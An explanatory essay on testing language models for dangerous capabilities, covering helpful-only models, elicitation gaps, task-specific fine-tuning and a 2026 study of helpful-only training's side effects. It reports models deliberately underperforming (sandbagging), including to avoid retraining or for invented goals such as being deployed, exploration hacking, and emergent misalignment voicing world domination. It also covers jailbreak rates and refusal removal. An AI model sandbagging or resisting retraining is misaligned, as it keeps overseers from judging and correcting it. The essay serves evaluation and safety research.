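# Why testing a helpful-only model can understate dangerous capabilities, and what fine-tuning toward an adversary's goal adds

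## Helpful-only models and what a dangerous-capability test claims

Developers of large language models test new models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. They give the model questions and tasks to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and they use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, since the model has done the tasks, but a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A developer who mistakes a failure of testing for a lack of ability will release the model with too little protection.

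Refusal is the best-known source of such mistakes. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up a good deal of chemistry, virology and programming. Post-training turns the result, called the base model, into an assistant, and includes safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models already refuse to some degree, so safety fine-tuning builds on an existing tendency. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests once the refusal policy was included in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a further layer of classifiers, separate programs that check an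 exchange as it happens and can block it. The safeguarded model is the version that ordinary users get, with its training to refuse in place.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the model declines or avoids giving the harmful information, even when it offers other help, and as compliance if the model voices concern but then supplies the information. A refusal earns no credit on a capability test because it contains no correct answer or workable plan. If a model could answer 70 of 100 virology questions correctly but refuses a random half of the 100, it will score about 35. If it refuses all of them, it will score 0, the same as a model that never learned any virology. For this reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of the answers separately. A model may know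 hazardous facts but refuse to give them, or it may refuse most requests and still produce something usable in the few it answers.

Developers get around the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. They may have to build this version for the test. As *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out, a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, which leaves no earlier version that doesn't refuse. Practice was uneven at first. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, OpenAI published results for its o1 model both before and after safety measures, Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model.

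Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of whether the model can run a simulated influence campaign. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so only the helpful-only version's result is evidence of what the model can do. That version attempted the tasks but stayed well below the skill needed to run such an operation on its own.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity, such as refusing, is what it tends to do. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, makes much the same distinction between two families of tests. In its terms, alignment evaluations test whether a system reliably behaves as its makers intended, while dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it enables a particular actor to accomplish. A model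 may be dangerous simply because it obediently helps a malicious user.

The line between skills and propensities is not sharp. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer says that he does not know how to separate them precisely and offers a practical definition instead. He defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will reach, on some measure of risk, in a particular deployment.

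An exam ordinarily gives a lower bound on ability. A student who scores 60 out of 100 has shown that she can get 60, but she might have scored 75 with more sleep or a better-worded paper. To treat the 60 as an upper bound, the examiner needs a separate argument that nothing she or anyone helping her could have done would have raised it much. Most of the dispute about helpful-only models concerns whether developers have such an argument for their capability tests.

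### The four steps of a capability evaluation

In Clymer's account, the developer first specifies a risk metric, a quantity that represents the harm in question. The metric can be yes-or-no or a count, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into company code in a month. For biology, Anthropic's metric is closer to yes or no. Its "CB-1" threshold is met if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

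Nobody can test that directly, so the developer builds a proxy, a safe or partial task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier parts of it. Anthropic's proxies for CB-1 include two long exercises in planning how to acquire a pathogen, and a set of virology questions with images.

The third step is capability elicitation, which is any procedure that tries to bring the model's performance on the proxy close to its best. Anthropic ran the automated biology tests on several snapshots of Claude Opus 5 from different points in training and on a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test as its estimate of the model's maximum capability. The scores on the long exercises were 0.802 and 0.872, and Anthropic considers results above 0.80 notable. On the image questions, the model scored 0.59, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

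The last step is to extrapolate from the proxy to the original metric. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly because it is broadly more capable than earlier models that the company already treated that way. This extrapolation can err in either direction. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, Anthropic is not confident that differences in score correspond to differences in real attempts. The automated biology tests also overstated what Opus 5 could do in longer work. It roughly matched the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on those tests but did much worse in a small trial of a 24-hour protein-design campaign, where Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and another delivered none.

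Testers choose which version of the model to test as part of the elicitation step, and any error in that step carries over into the extrapolation. If they test the safeguarded model, the proxy score may be low because of safeguards that an adversary can remove.

How much the testers must do depends on who that adversary is. For human adversaries, Redwood Research describes elicitation as substitution, where a red team (people who play the attacker) stands in for the real attackers and must be at least as dangerous as they are. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists and has more skill per person. The same team would not match the whole community of people who modify open models, whose methods also keep improving after the test. A threat model therefore has to state the adversary's access, as well as skill and money,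 because access determines which of the following methods the adversary can use.

### Ways to raise a score, and the access each needs

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the task. It doesn't change the model, so anyone who can send the model text can do it. Anthropic used a similar method on an RNA sequence design task. It gave models eight reports from another model's earlier attempts, with their scores, and told them to improve on those approaches. It also raised the limit on tool use from two hours to 24 and doubled the text allowance, so the comparison with the plain version of the task does not isolate the effect of the examples.

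A jailbreak is an input that gets a safeguarded model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. It too changes only the input, and it needs no more than a chat window or an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Jailbreaks have become harder to find for some models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measures the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In a November 2026 report, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts that chance at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 5.7%, twelve attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of success if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may close the attacker's account, so this estimate is only a rough guide. A successful jailbreak removes a refusal but does not by itself teach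 the model anything.

A scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and program loop around a model that lets it act as an agent, running code, reading the result and trying again. Because a scaffold changes the model's surroundings, building one takes an API and some programming skill but not access to the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. In the plain version of the RNA task, for example, models had a closed computing environment with a graphics processor, standard scientific software and an allowance of one million tokens (short pieces of text). CSIS lists scaffolds, prompts, tools, time and user skill as factors that substantially change performance, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* adds that a scaffold better than any now in use may raise the score even of a model that refuses nothing.

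The usual way to make a helpful-only model is anti-refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further and rewards it for complying with harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, so it requires access to them or to a fine-tuning service that allows such training. Anyone with enough computing power can do it to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. With a closed model, normally only the developer can, and outside testers depend on the versions they are given. Anthropic gives its external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The research organisation FAR.AI has published a toolkit for open-weight models, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which removes refusals either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing. In its tests on Llama-3 models of different sizes,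 the larger models showed more dangerous capability once the safeguards were removed. Removal is not always complete, and the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. It also changes the weights and needs the same access, plus someone who can produce good demonstrations. Developers can use SFT to remove refusals, and Redwood Research notes that this takes very few examples because "do not refuse" is a simple rule to learn. They can also use it for task-specific fine-tuning, which is further training on the task the adversary cares about or on close stand-ins for it. Demonstrations may limit how well task-specific fine-tuning works, because they are expensive when experts have to write them and because a model that imitates people may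 do worse than one that works in its own way. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did, and demonstrations by those humans would hardly have taught that habit.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, with a score as the reward. Like training on demonstrations, it changes the model's weights, but it requires a way to score attempts and enough computing power to generate and grade a great many of them. Its advantage is that the model can find strategies that no person would have thought to demonstrate. But RL strengthens only what the model happens to try, and the model may never try the good strategies if the space of possible strategies is very large. Clymer adds two further weaknesses. Human graders may be unable to tell a weak attempt from the model's best,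 in which case the reward does not punish underperformance. A model might also avoid promising strategies on purpose so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

Testers can combine these methods. They often prompt and scaffold a helpful-only model, which is convenient because the same model can be used to test every dangerous capability on the list, whereas task-specific fine-tuning requires a new round of training for each. But this approach may leave an elicitation gap, which is the difference between the test score and the score a given adversary could reach. The size of the gap depends on both the test and the adversary. It may be zero, or even negative, for a novice with a chat window, and large for a well-funded group that holds the weights and can train on its own task. Anthropic calls drawing the maximum scientific help out of a model "a challenging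 and error-prone process", even for expert researchers with long experience of language models. Anti-refusal training addresses only one cause of the gap, so some capability may still be unmeasured after the refusals are gone.

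## The argument for training toward the adversary's goal, and its conditions

Some notation makes it easier to say what a helpful-only test leaves unmeasured. Let B stand for an adversary's resources, meaning access, skill and money, and let R(B) be the set of all systems that the adversary could build from the model with those resources. A system here is the model together with any prompts, scaffold or further training that the adversary adds. If s(m) is the score of system m on the task the adversary cares about, the capability at stake is the highest score in the set:

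C(B) = max s(m), over all systems m in R(B)

An adversary who can train the model's weights could do anti-refusal training. The helpful-only model, h, therefore belongs to R(B), and its score s(h) is a lower bound on the capability C(B). The elicitation gap is the difference, C(B) − s(h).

Task-specific fine-tuning searches more of the set than anti-refusal training because it rewards better answers over worse ones, which anti-refusal training need not do. But the fine-tuned model, f, is also only one member of R(B), so s(f) ≤ C(B). The developer has tried one training dataset and one group of settings, and another run might have gone better. The definition also doesn't guarantee that s(f) ≥ s(h). *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that training far past the proper stopping point, or with badly chosen settings, can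 leave a model worse at predicting new examples than before. A poor training run can therefore score below a good prompt, so a developer who has tried both should use the higher score.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a formal treatment of the limits of AI evaluation, assumes that a larger elicitation budget adds to the distinctions a system can draw and never removes any. Similarly, the maximum C(B) never falls as the budget B grows, because an adversary with more resources can still do everything that one with fewer can. A single training run, however, could produce a less capable model with a larger budget.

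All these scores are lower bounds, so none of them can show on its own that a capability is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that had seemed weak on a cybersecurity test until a new scaffold, Project Naptime, let it exploit 71% of the vulnerabilities on a single attempt and 100% with several. That gain required no training, so a model can score below its true capability because of a poor scaffold as well as a lack of fine-tuning. The same caution applies to the helpful-only version's low score on Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Claude Opus 5.

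### An invented example

Suppose a developer runs three versions of a model on the same 100 tasks. All the numbers below are invented.

| System | Refused | Tried and failed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded model | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Helpful-only model | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The score rises by 40 points from the top row to the bottom. Removing refusals accounts for 25 of those points, and training on the task adds the other 15 by improving the model's skill. This split assumes that all 25 new solutions come from the 60 tasks the model used to refuse, and that anti-refusal training didn't change its results on the other 40.

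If the developer had decided beforehand that a score of 50 calls for stronger safeguards, the helpful-only model's 45 would fall below that threshold and the fine-tuned model's 60 would exceed it. With 100 tasks, a score of 45 has a standard error of about 5 points, so the developer shouldn't treat it as clearly below 50 anyway. But running more tasks would only make the helpful-only estimate more precise. It would not reveal the 15 points that fine-tuning adds.

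OpenAI corrects for refusals without using another model. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes the safety report for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, which says OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get "a conservative upper bound on performance". In the example this gives 80, the highest score that removing refusals could produce if it changed nothing else. C(B) could be higher, since task-specific fine-tuning might also turn some of the 20 failures into successes. But 80 may be far too high for the model as it stands, and the post attributes the few large jumps in Astra's scores to this adjustment rather than to new ability.

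### What the adversary can reach

The lower bound holds only if h belongs to R(B), which isn't true for many adversaries. Someone with only a chat window, for instance, can't retrain the model. In the example, suppose jailbreaks work on 36 of the 60 refused tasks, and the model solves those at the helpful-only model's rate of 25 in 60. This attacker reaches 20 + 15 = 35, so the helpful-only test overstates the danger they pose by 10 points, and the fine-tuned test overstates it by 25.

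The case for testing a closed model with task-specific fine-tuning depends on how likely it is that someone will steal the weights or get harmful training past the developer's checks. While the weights stay private, few people could carry out the threat this test measures. But a thief who copies them can do whatever someone with an open-weight model can do, given the same skill and computing power. A company that sells fine-tuning also gives its customers part of that ability, subject to any checks it makes on their data. For an open-weight model, the case doesn't depend on theft or weak checks, because the developer has already released the weights.

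R(B) also grows after the test, as people publish better methods. Clymer suggests that developers forecast these improvements and repeat their tests as they arrive. This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to account for future methods before release.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard for a developer's effort at the score a motivated bad actor could likely reach, including through fine-tuning, prompting techniques and extra computation at the time of use. It concedes that some further improvement will always be possible, so there is no clear stopping point. A developer could put in more effort, weighted for quality, than any likely adversary, but the paper considers this probably too conservative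 and leaves the right amount open. The formula has the same weakness, because C(B) is no better defined than the threat model that supplies B.

Clymer calls this exercise human-bounding elicitation, since its purpose is to bound what a person could do with the model. Joe Carlsmith says in a footnote to *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* that if the worry is what other people could do with a model, a test should be accurate to the extent that the testers are about as good as those people at bringing out the dangerous behaviour. A tester who only prompts a helpful-only model fails that condition when the adversary can train the model. This seems to me the plainest case for task-specific fine-tuning, because it holds whether or not the model is hiding anything.

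### Revealing a skill and teaching one

The score in the example doesn't show whether the 15 points added by task-specific fine-tuning come from a skill the model already had but used unreliably, or from one it learned in training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate the two cases using "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours inside this set more frequent reveals a capability, and training that enlarges the set creates one. Both SFT and RL can do either, depending on where the demonstrations or attempts come from.

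Their mathematics shows why revealing a skill can look like creating one. RL on language models commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gives response y with probability p₀(y), the reward for y is r(y), and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training gives y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If a model starts out giving a good response one time in 1,000 and a poor one half the time, the good response becomes the more common of the two once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 500, or about 6.2. A test that samples one answer per question could register this shift as a sudden new ability, though the model could already produce the good response.

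An adversary might not need training to exploit such a skill. If a model solves a task once in 100 tries, 100 independent tries have about a 63% chance of including at least one solution, and anyone who can recognise the solution can pick it out. Training helps more when the adversary can't tell good answers from bad, or when a task has many steps. For example, raising the model's success rate on each step of a ten-step plan from 80% to 95% raises the whole plan's success rate from about 11% to about 60%.

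Donoway and colleagues propose measuring the difference in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions. They add up these losses and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

excess description length = total loss during training − n × (average loss of the finished model on new examples)

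Using invented numbers again, suppose three training examples take 4, 2 and 1 bits to encode, and the finished model needs 1 bit per new example. The excess is 7 − 3 = 4 bits, which measures how much generally useful information the model has absorbed. Eliciting a latent skill should require little of this information, much less than teaching a new skill.

Experiments support this. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other ordinary tasks, and reports that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered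 up to half of the performance gap between the original and the fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These results come from harmless tasks, so they apply to weapons or hacking only by analogy, but they suggest that an adversary with little money could bring out a latent skill.

Task-specific fine-tuning may overstate what an adversary could achieve. If a developer hires virologists to write demonstrations, the trained model may score well because of what the virologists knew, and an adversary without virologists could not repeat the result. Developers can avoid this by training only on material that the adversary in the threat model could obtain. A well-funded group might have its own experts, and in that case the taught skill belongs in C(B) like any other, because for a human adversary, revealing a skill and teaching one differ only in the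 resources required.

The difference matters more when the developer wants to know what the model might do by itself, since the released model won't receive the extra training. Clymer gives the example of a model trained to evade safety testing whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do this, so success after training would be no evidence of what the model could do before. Developers can avoid teaching to the test by training on tasks unlike those in the test, but the more the tasks differ, the less certain it is that training will fix a fault that affects the test.

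### When prompting a helpful-only model is enough

Clymer's two arguments about elicitation concern the model's own behaviour. He calls this kind of elicitation generalization-bounding, because the danger is that something in ordinary use might trigger behaviour that did not appear in the test. He also assumes a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change.

One forerunner is Evan Hubinger's 2023 post *When can we trust model evaluations?*, which sorts tests by what a deceptive model would have to do to defeat them. Without fine-tuning, the model only has to answer badly. If testers use RL, it has to avoid ever trying the actions that would earn a reward. If they use SFT on examples drawn from the same source as the test, it has to interfere with how training changes its own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger thought this would be very difficult,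 so he put the most trust in SFT. Clymer worries more about mundane failures, such as too few demonstrations.

Clymer's argument for prompting a helpful-only model begins with the claim that the developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. He names three causes:

- Sandbagging, in his sense, is strategic. The model does badly on dangerous tasks in order to appear safer than it is.
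- Harm aversion is a reluctance to do dangerous tasks that persists even though the developer trained the model to be helpful only.
- Imitation of humans holds a model back when people are a poor guide to the task. Asked to fool a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, the model may write what a person would say to such a request and never work out how to fool the probe.

The next claim is that helpful-only training removes most of these faults. Clymer's test is whether a fault is "unconcentrated", meaning that if it would appear in the evaluation, it would probably also appear in helpful-only training. Harm aversion probably passes this test, because if the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the training, the model will show its reluctance there and the training will reduce it. Imitation of humans is a harder case, since a model can comply fully with a request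 and still carry it out as a person would.

The last claim is that whatever remains is unlikely. This mostly concerns sandbagging, in which a model could hold back on only the few tasks that matter most. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence against it: the model can't work out sandbagging strategies, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do. Also, if a model held back on a few tasks, its results there would look odd, and if it held back on many, ordinary training would tend to remove the behavior. This argument is weaker when nobody knows what score to expect. For example, few people could say how well a given model should do at fooling probes, so a low score would raise no suspicion.

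### When task-specific fine-tuning is enough

If the developer can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, they can use Clymer's other argument, which relies on training to remove it. The developer trains the model on some dangerous tasks and tests it on others. The test result bounds the model's dangerous capabilities only if any fault that affects the test also appears in training, the resulting underperformance lowers the reward or raises the loss, and training then removes the fault.

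Sandbagging may not appear in training because there are so few tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing, with collusion between AI systems among the test tasks. The training would not correct a model that sandbagged only on collusion. A model trained on demonstrations might also recognise that someone else wrote them. It could then imitate them faithfully in training and still underperform when it generates its own text in the test. Developers could mix human and model text at irregular intervals to make the two harder to tell apart.

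Clymer thinks people may be able to recognise or demonstrate good work for some time yet, and so penalise underperformance, because a person can spend a week preparing or checking an action that an agent produces in five minutes. People could lose this ability sooner on tasks where models have a special advantage, such as recalling obscure facts from the internet.

Removing sandbagging should take few examples, as removing refusals does, but even a good training signal may not remove all of it, because rare sandbagging adds little to the loss over a large training set. This is a serious problem when success on any one of many tasks would be dangerous. Developers may also be unable to train for some skills this way. For example, a model might be able to learn from experience over a month of use because shorter tasks taught it how to learn, but the developer might have no practical way to train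 it over a month.

RL is also vulnerable to exploration hacking. Clymer proposes that a human overseer suggest a promising strategy, tell the model to try it, and check that it does. This works only if someone can think of a promising strategy. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, by Carlsmith, gives the example of a computer that nobody knows how to hack, set up to show a blue banana on its screen only if someone succeeds. Success is easy to check, but if the model makes only bad attempts, there is nothing to reward, and no one can demonstrate a good one. Carlsmith hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods could still get a model to do such a task if it is able to, provided the model is not wildly superhuman. He is unsure whether this is true. One reason it might be is that a model often can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate, so withholding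 effort risks the retraining it was meant to avoid.

### Evidence on sandbagging since early 2025

In early 2025, Clymer did not think models were capable enough to sandbag selectively. If developers could justify that belief, he wrote, "Prompting a helpful-only model will do." He added that nobody had investigated the question rigorously.

*AI Sandbagging*, from 2024, reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be prompted to underperform on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. Following an instruction to do badly is very different from deciding to, but models have since become easier to prompt into it. In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an example before it could sandbag machine-learning research effectively, while the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed only an instruction. Simple automated monitors missed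 the sandbagging, although Anthropic expected people to notice it.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether RL can restore performance that a model withholds. They trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform on biology or programming tasks in certain contexts, then applied RL. On the programming tasks, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases, and the altered one passed about 20% in the context where it held back. RL left the most strongly altered models near 20%. On the biology tasks, the altered model became less accurate during RL in the context where it held back, even though the training rewarded accuracy. SFT was far more effective. About 100 steps on good solutions from a smaller model restored programming performance, and ten steps on correct examples restored performance on the main biology test.

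The result fits Hubinger's ranking and weakens any claim that RL on the adversary's task is a safe upper bound. It is limited, though, because the researchers built the fault in, the models reasoned openly about holding back, and automated monitors could detect them. SFT also depended on correct demonstrations, which a developer may not have for the tasks it fears most.

Jang and colleagues also examined frontier models that no one had trained to hold back. Given enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their own exploration, and they did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the system prompt supplied it. The researchers concluded that the models were limited by their tendency to act on such plans rather than their ability to form them. That undercuts the first kind of evidence Clymer listed, that a model can't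 work out how to sandbag. A developer who wants to rely on prompting alone now has to argue that the model won't sandbag, which is a claim about propensity.

Evaluators may misjudge a model even when they are allowed to train it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team that could train the five models it was examining misjudged three of them. Helpful-only training does not reliably reduce sandbagging either. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged on arithmetic much more often than the safeguarded version when its instructions gave it a goal that high scores would undermine.

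## Helpful-only models examined in 2026

The finding that helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged on arithmetic comes from *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a broader 2026 study of five helpful-only models. The researchers were in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which both train people in AI safety research. Three of the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. One was Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and the other was a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusal behaviour removed.

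The researchers looked for side effects of helpful-only training, which they say nobody had studied carefully before. They warn that the faults they found could be very dangerous when developers use such models to evaluate dangerous capabilities. But they measured the models' behavior, not how far the models fall short of their full ability on dangerous tasks. A fault can make a model unpleasant or unsafe to use without lowering its score on a capability test, so each finding needs to be assessed separately.

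### Faults that could lower a capability score

Most of the models complied with almost every request in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests used to measure compliance. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused on this and several other tests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. These remaining refusals lower a model's score just as a safeguarded model's refusals do, but testers can find them by reading the answers.

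The researchers also worried that anti-refusal training might teach a shallow habit that fails outside the topics it covers. But the helpful-only Qwen models they trained only in English also complied with most harmful requests in Chinese, which is some evidence against that concern.

Sandbagging is harder to spot than refusal, because a model that sandbags still gives an answer. On the arithmetic test, the safeguarded version of Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version wrote in its reasoning that it was putting its assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Anti-refusal training may have made the model more obedient to its instructions, even when they implied that it should do badly. If so, testers could avoid the problem by not assigning such a goal. The other four helpful-only models sandbagged less than their safeguarded versions or about as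 much, so the problem is specific to this model and not a general effect of the training.

The censorship results are the most instructive for capability testing. Alibaba trains Qwen models not to answer questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The researchers counted an answer as censored if the model refused or gave the government's framing of the subject. The table covers models that reasoned before answering and splits their censored answers into those two groups. The refusal column is the total censored answers minus those that gave the government's framing.

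| Model | Refused | Gave the government's framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original | 21.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5, refusals removed | 0% | 96.5% |
| Jinx 32B | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Removing Qwen3.5's refusals hardly changed how much it censored, since the total went from 93.5% to 96.5%. The model stopped declining to answer and gave slanted answers instead. A tester who only counted refusals would conclude that the model was now fully cooperative, but on a test with factual answers many of its replies would still be wrong. (The figure for Sonnet 4 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.)

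This applies to biology or hacking only by analogy. If a developer had taught a model to give vague or false answers on a dangerous subject as well as to refuse, removing the refusals might leave the bad answers in place. Removing refusals doesn't always preserve the slant, though. The researchers' own anti-refusal training made Qwen models refuse fewer of the sensitive questions, and in some cases it also reduced the slant, although the training data contained nothing about censorship.

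A reader commenting on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes a similar effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. After the reader removed a model's refusals, the model stated the popular falsehood more readily, though a probe of its internal activity indicated that it still represented the true answer. If this informal report of one experiment holds up, removing refusals can itself make a model give worse answers than it is capable of.

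### Faults that would leave most scores alone

When users asked about harmful answers they had given to StrongREJECT requests, Jinx 32B and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and disavowed the answers as inappropriate. On a test that asks one question at a time, this regret comes too late to affect the score. On a task with many exchanges, a model that regrets its earlier work might stop or undo it, although the study didn't test for that.

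Regret could also be a sign of harm aversion, which Clymer lists among the causes of underperformance. The researchers checked for something similar in their own helpful-only versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using probes that detect internal signals associated with emotions. Harmful requests produced stronger signals of guilt and desperation than harmless ones, but these were generally weaker than positive signals such as calm. The researchers concluded that the training probably did not leave strong negative states hidden behind compliant answers. This is modest evidence against lingering harm aversion, since a model could hold back on a task without any such signal.

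Four of the five models, all except Sonnet 4.5, supported and validated users who expressed delusions. This fault could affect a trial in which people with little training try to plan something with the model's help. If the model accepted a novice's mistaken plan, the novice would be less successful, and the trial would understate how much a more critical version of the model could help. The fault would not affect results on a fixed set of virology questions, because the questions don't involve a deluded user.

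The study also found emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jinx 32B's answers to eight ordinary questions included suggestions of dangerous or criminal actions, wishes for world domination and, occasionally, invented system instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. The altered Qwen3.5 model was also somewhat misaligned on several tests.

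Misaligned answers from a helpful-only model are a problem for tests of propensity, because they may come from the helpful-only training rather than from anything in the released model. A developer therefore can't learn whether the released model would seek power just by asking the helpful-only version. Misaligned answers would not by themselves lower a score on a hacking or biology test.

Poor steerability, meaning that a model does not adjust its behaviour to instructions, would not lower scores either. Most of the helpful-only models still complied with harmful requests when their system prompt explicitly told them to refuse, though they could follow other system prompts. The training seems to have broken their ability to refuse rather than made them do whatever the operator asks. That is enough for a test in which the operator wants the model to comply.

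### What the training data does, and a remedy

The researchers did not know how most of these models had been made, so they could not say what had caused the faults. To find out, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and included maths problems to preserve general ability. These models showed many of the same faults. They were somewhat misaligned, generally became more so as training went on, and very often expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers.

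Any further training can change a model, so the researchers ran a control. They repeated the supervised fine-tuning but replaced the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still complied with few harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned, so the content of the training data, rather than fine-tuning itself, seems to have caused the misalignment. The control doesn't show where every fault came from, because it covered only supervised fine-tuning, whereas the main experiments also used RL. The published comparison also covers only harmful compliance and misaligned answers, not regret or agreement with delusions.

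Harmless data may have a different effect on a model that is already helpful-only. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training. Fine-tuning it on some harmless datasets written by people, or on artificial examples of gaming a score, raised that rate to as much as three times the original. The researchers did not know whether other models would respond the same way. The two results are compatible, since harmless data could amplify existing misalignment without creating it. Fine-tuning a helpful-only model on an adversary's task may therefore change more than the skill developers are trying to measure, even when the training material is innocuous.

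To reduce misaligned answers, regret and censorship, the 2026 study trained helpful-only models to have a consistent character. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave and why, and added questions about it to the training. Compared with plain anti-refusal training, this reduced all three problems while keeping compliance with harmful requests high. The models were also better at refusing when a system prompt told them to. They still often validated delusions, despite training meant to prevent this.

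A variant that also trained the models on artificial documents based on the constitution produced the most consistent character. These models very rarely expressed regret, and when asked how they felt about a harmful answer, they typically denied having feelings or ethical qualms. The researchers also looked for misalignment that appears only under certain triggers, for example by asking about power-seeking right after a harmful exchange, and found only a small increase. The character was still imperfect, since the models often said, when asked directly, that they had been trained to be harmless.

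But the same variant sandbagged significantly more than the safeguarded models or the study's other helpful-only models. In the arithmetic test, the models were told that doing well could lead to retraining, and they reasoned explicitly that completing the task would interfere with their assigned goal. They occasionally sandbagged even when the system prompt contained no goal, and in some of those cases their reasoning referred to a goal they had invented, such as being deployed or preventing unlearning (training that removes knowledge from a model).

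This is the study's most troubling result for capability testing. The document-trained variant is the most likely to give a falsely low score, yet it also refuses least, expresses the least regret and describes itself most consistently, which are qualities a developer would naturally want in a helpful-only model. Explicit reasoning made the sandbagging easy to detect here, and simple arithmetic under threat of retraining is very different from a test of bioweapons knowledge. Still, a developer who checks only for refusals and odd behaviour could pick the wrong model.

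### Refusals in base models

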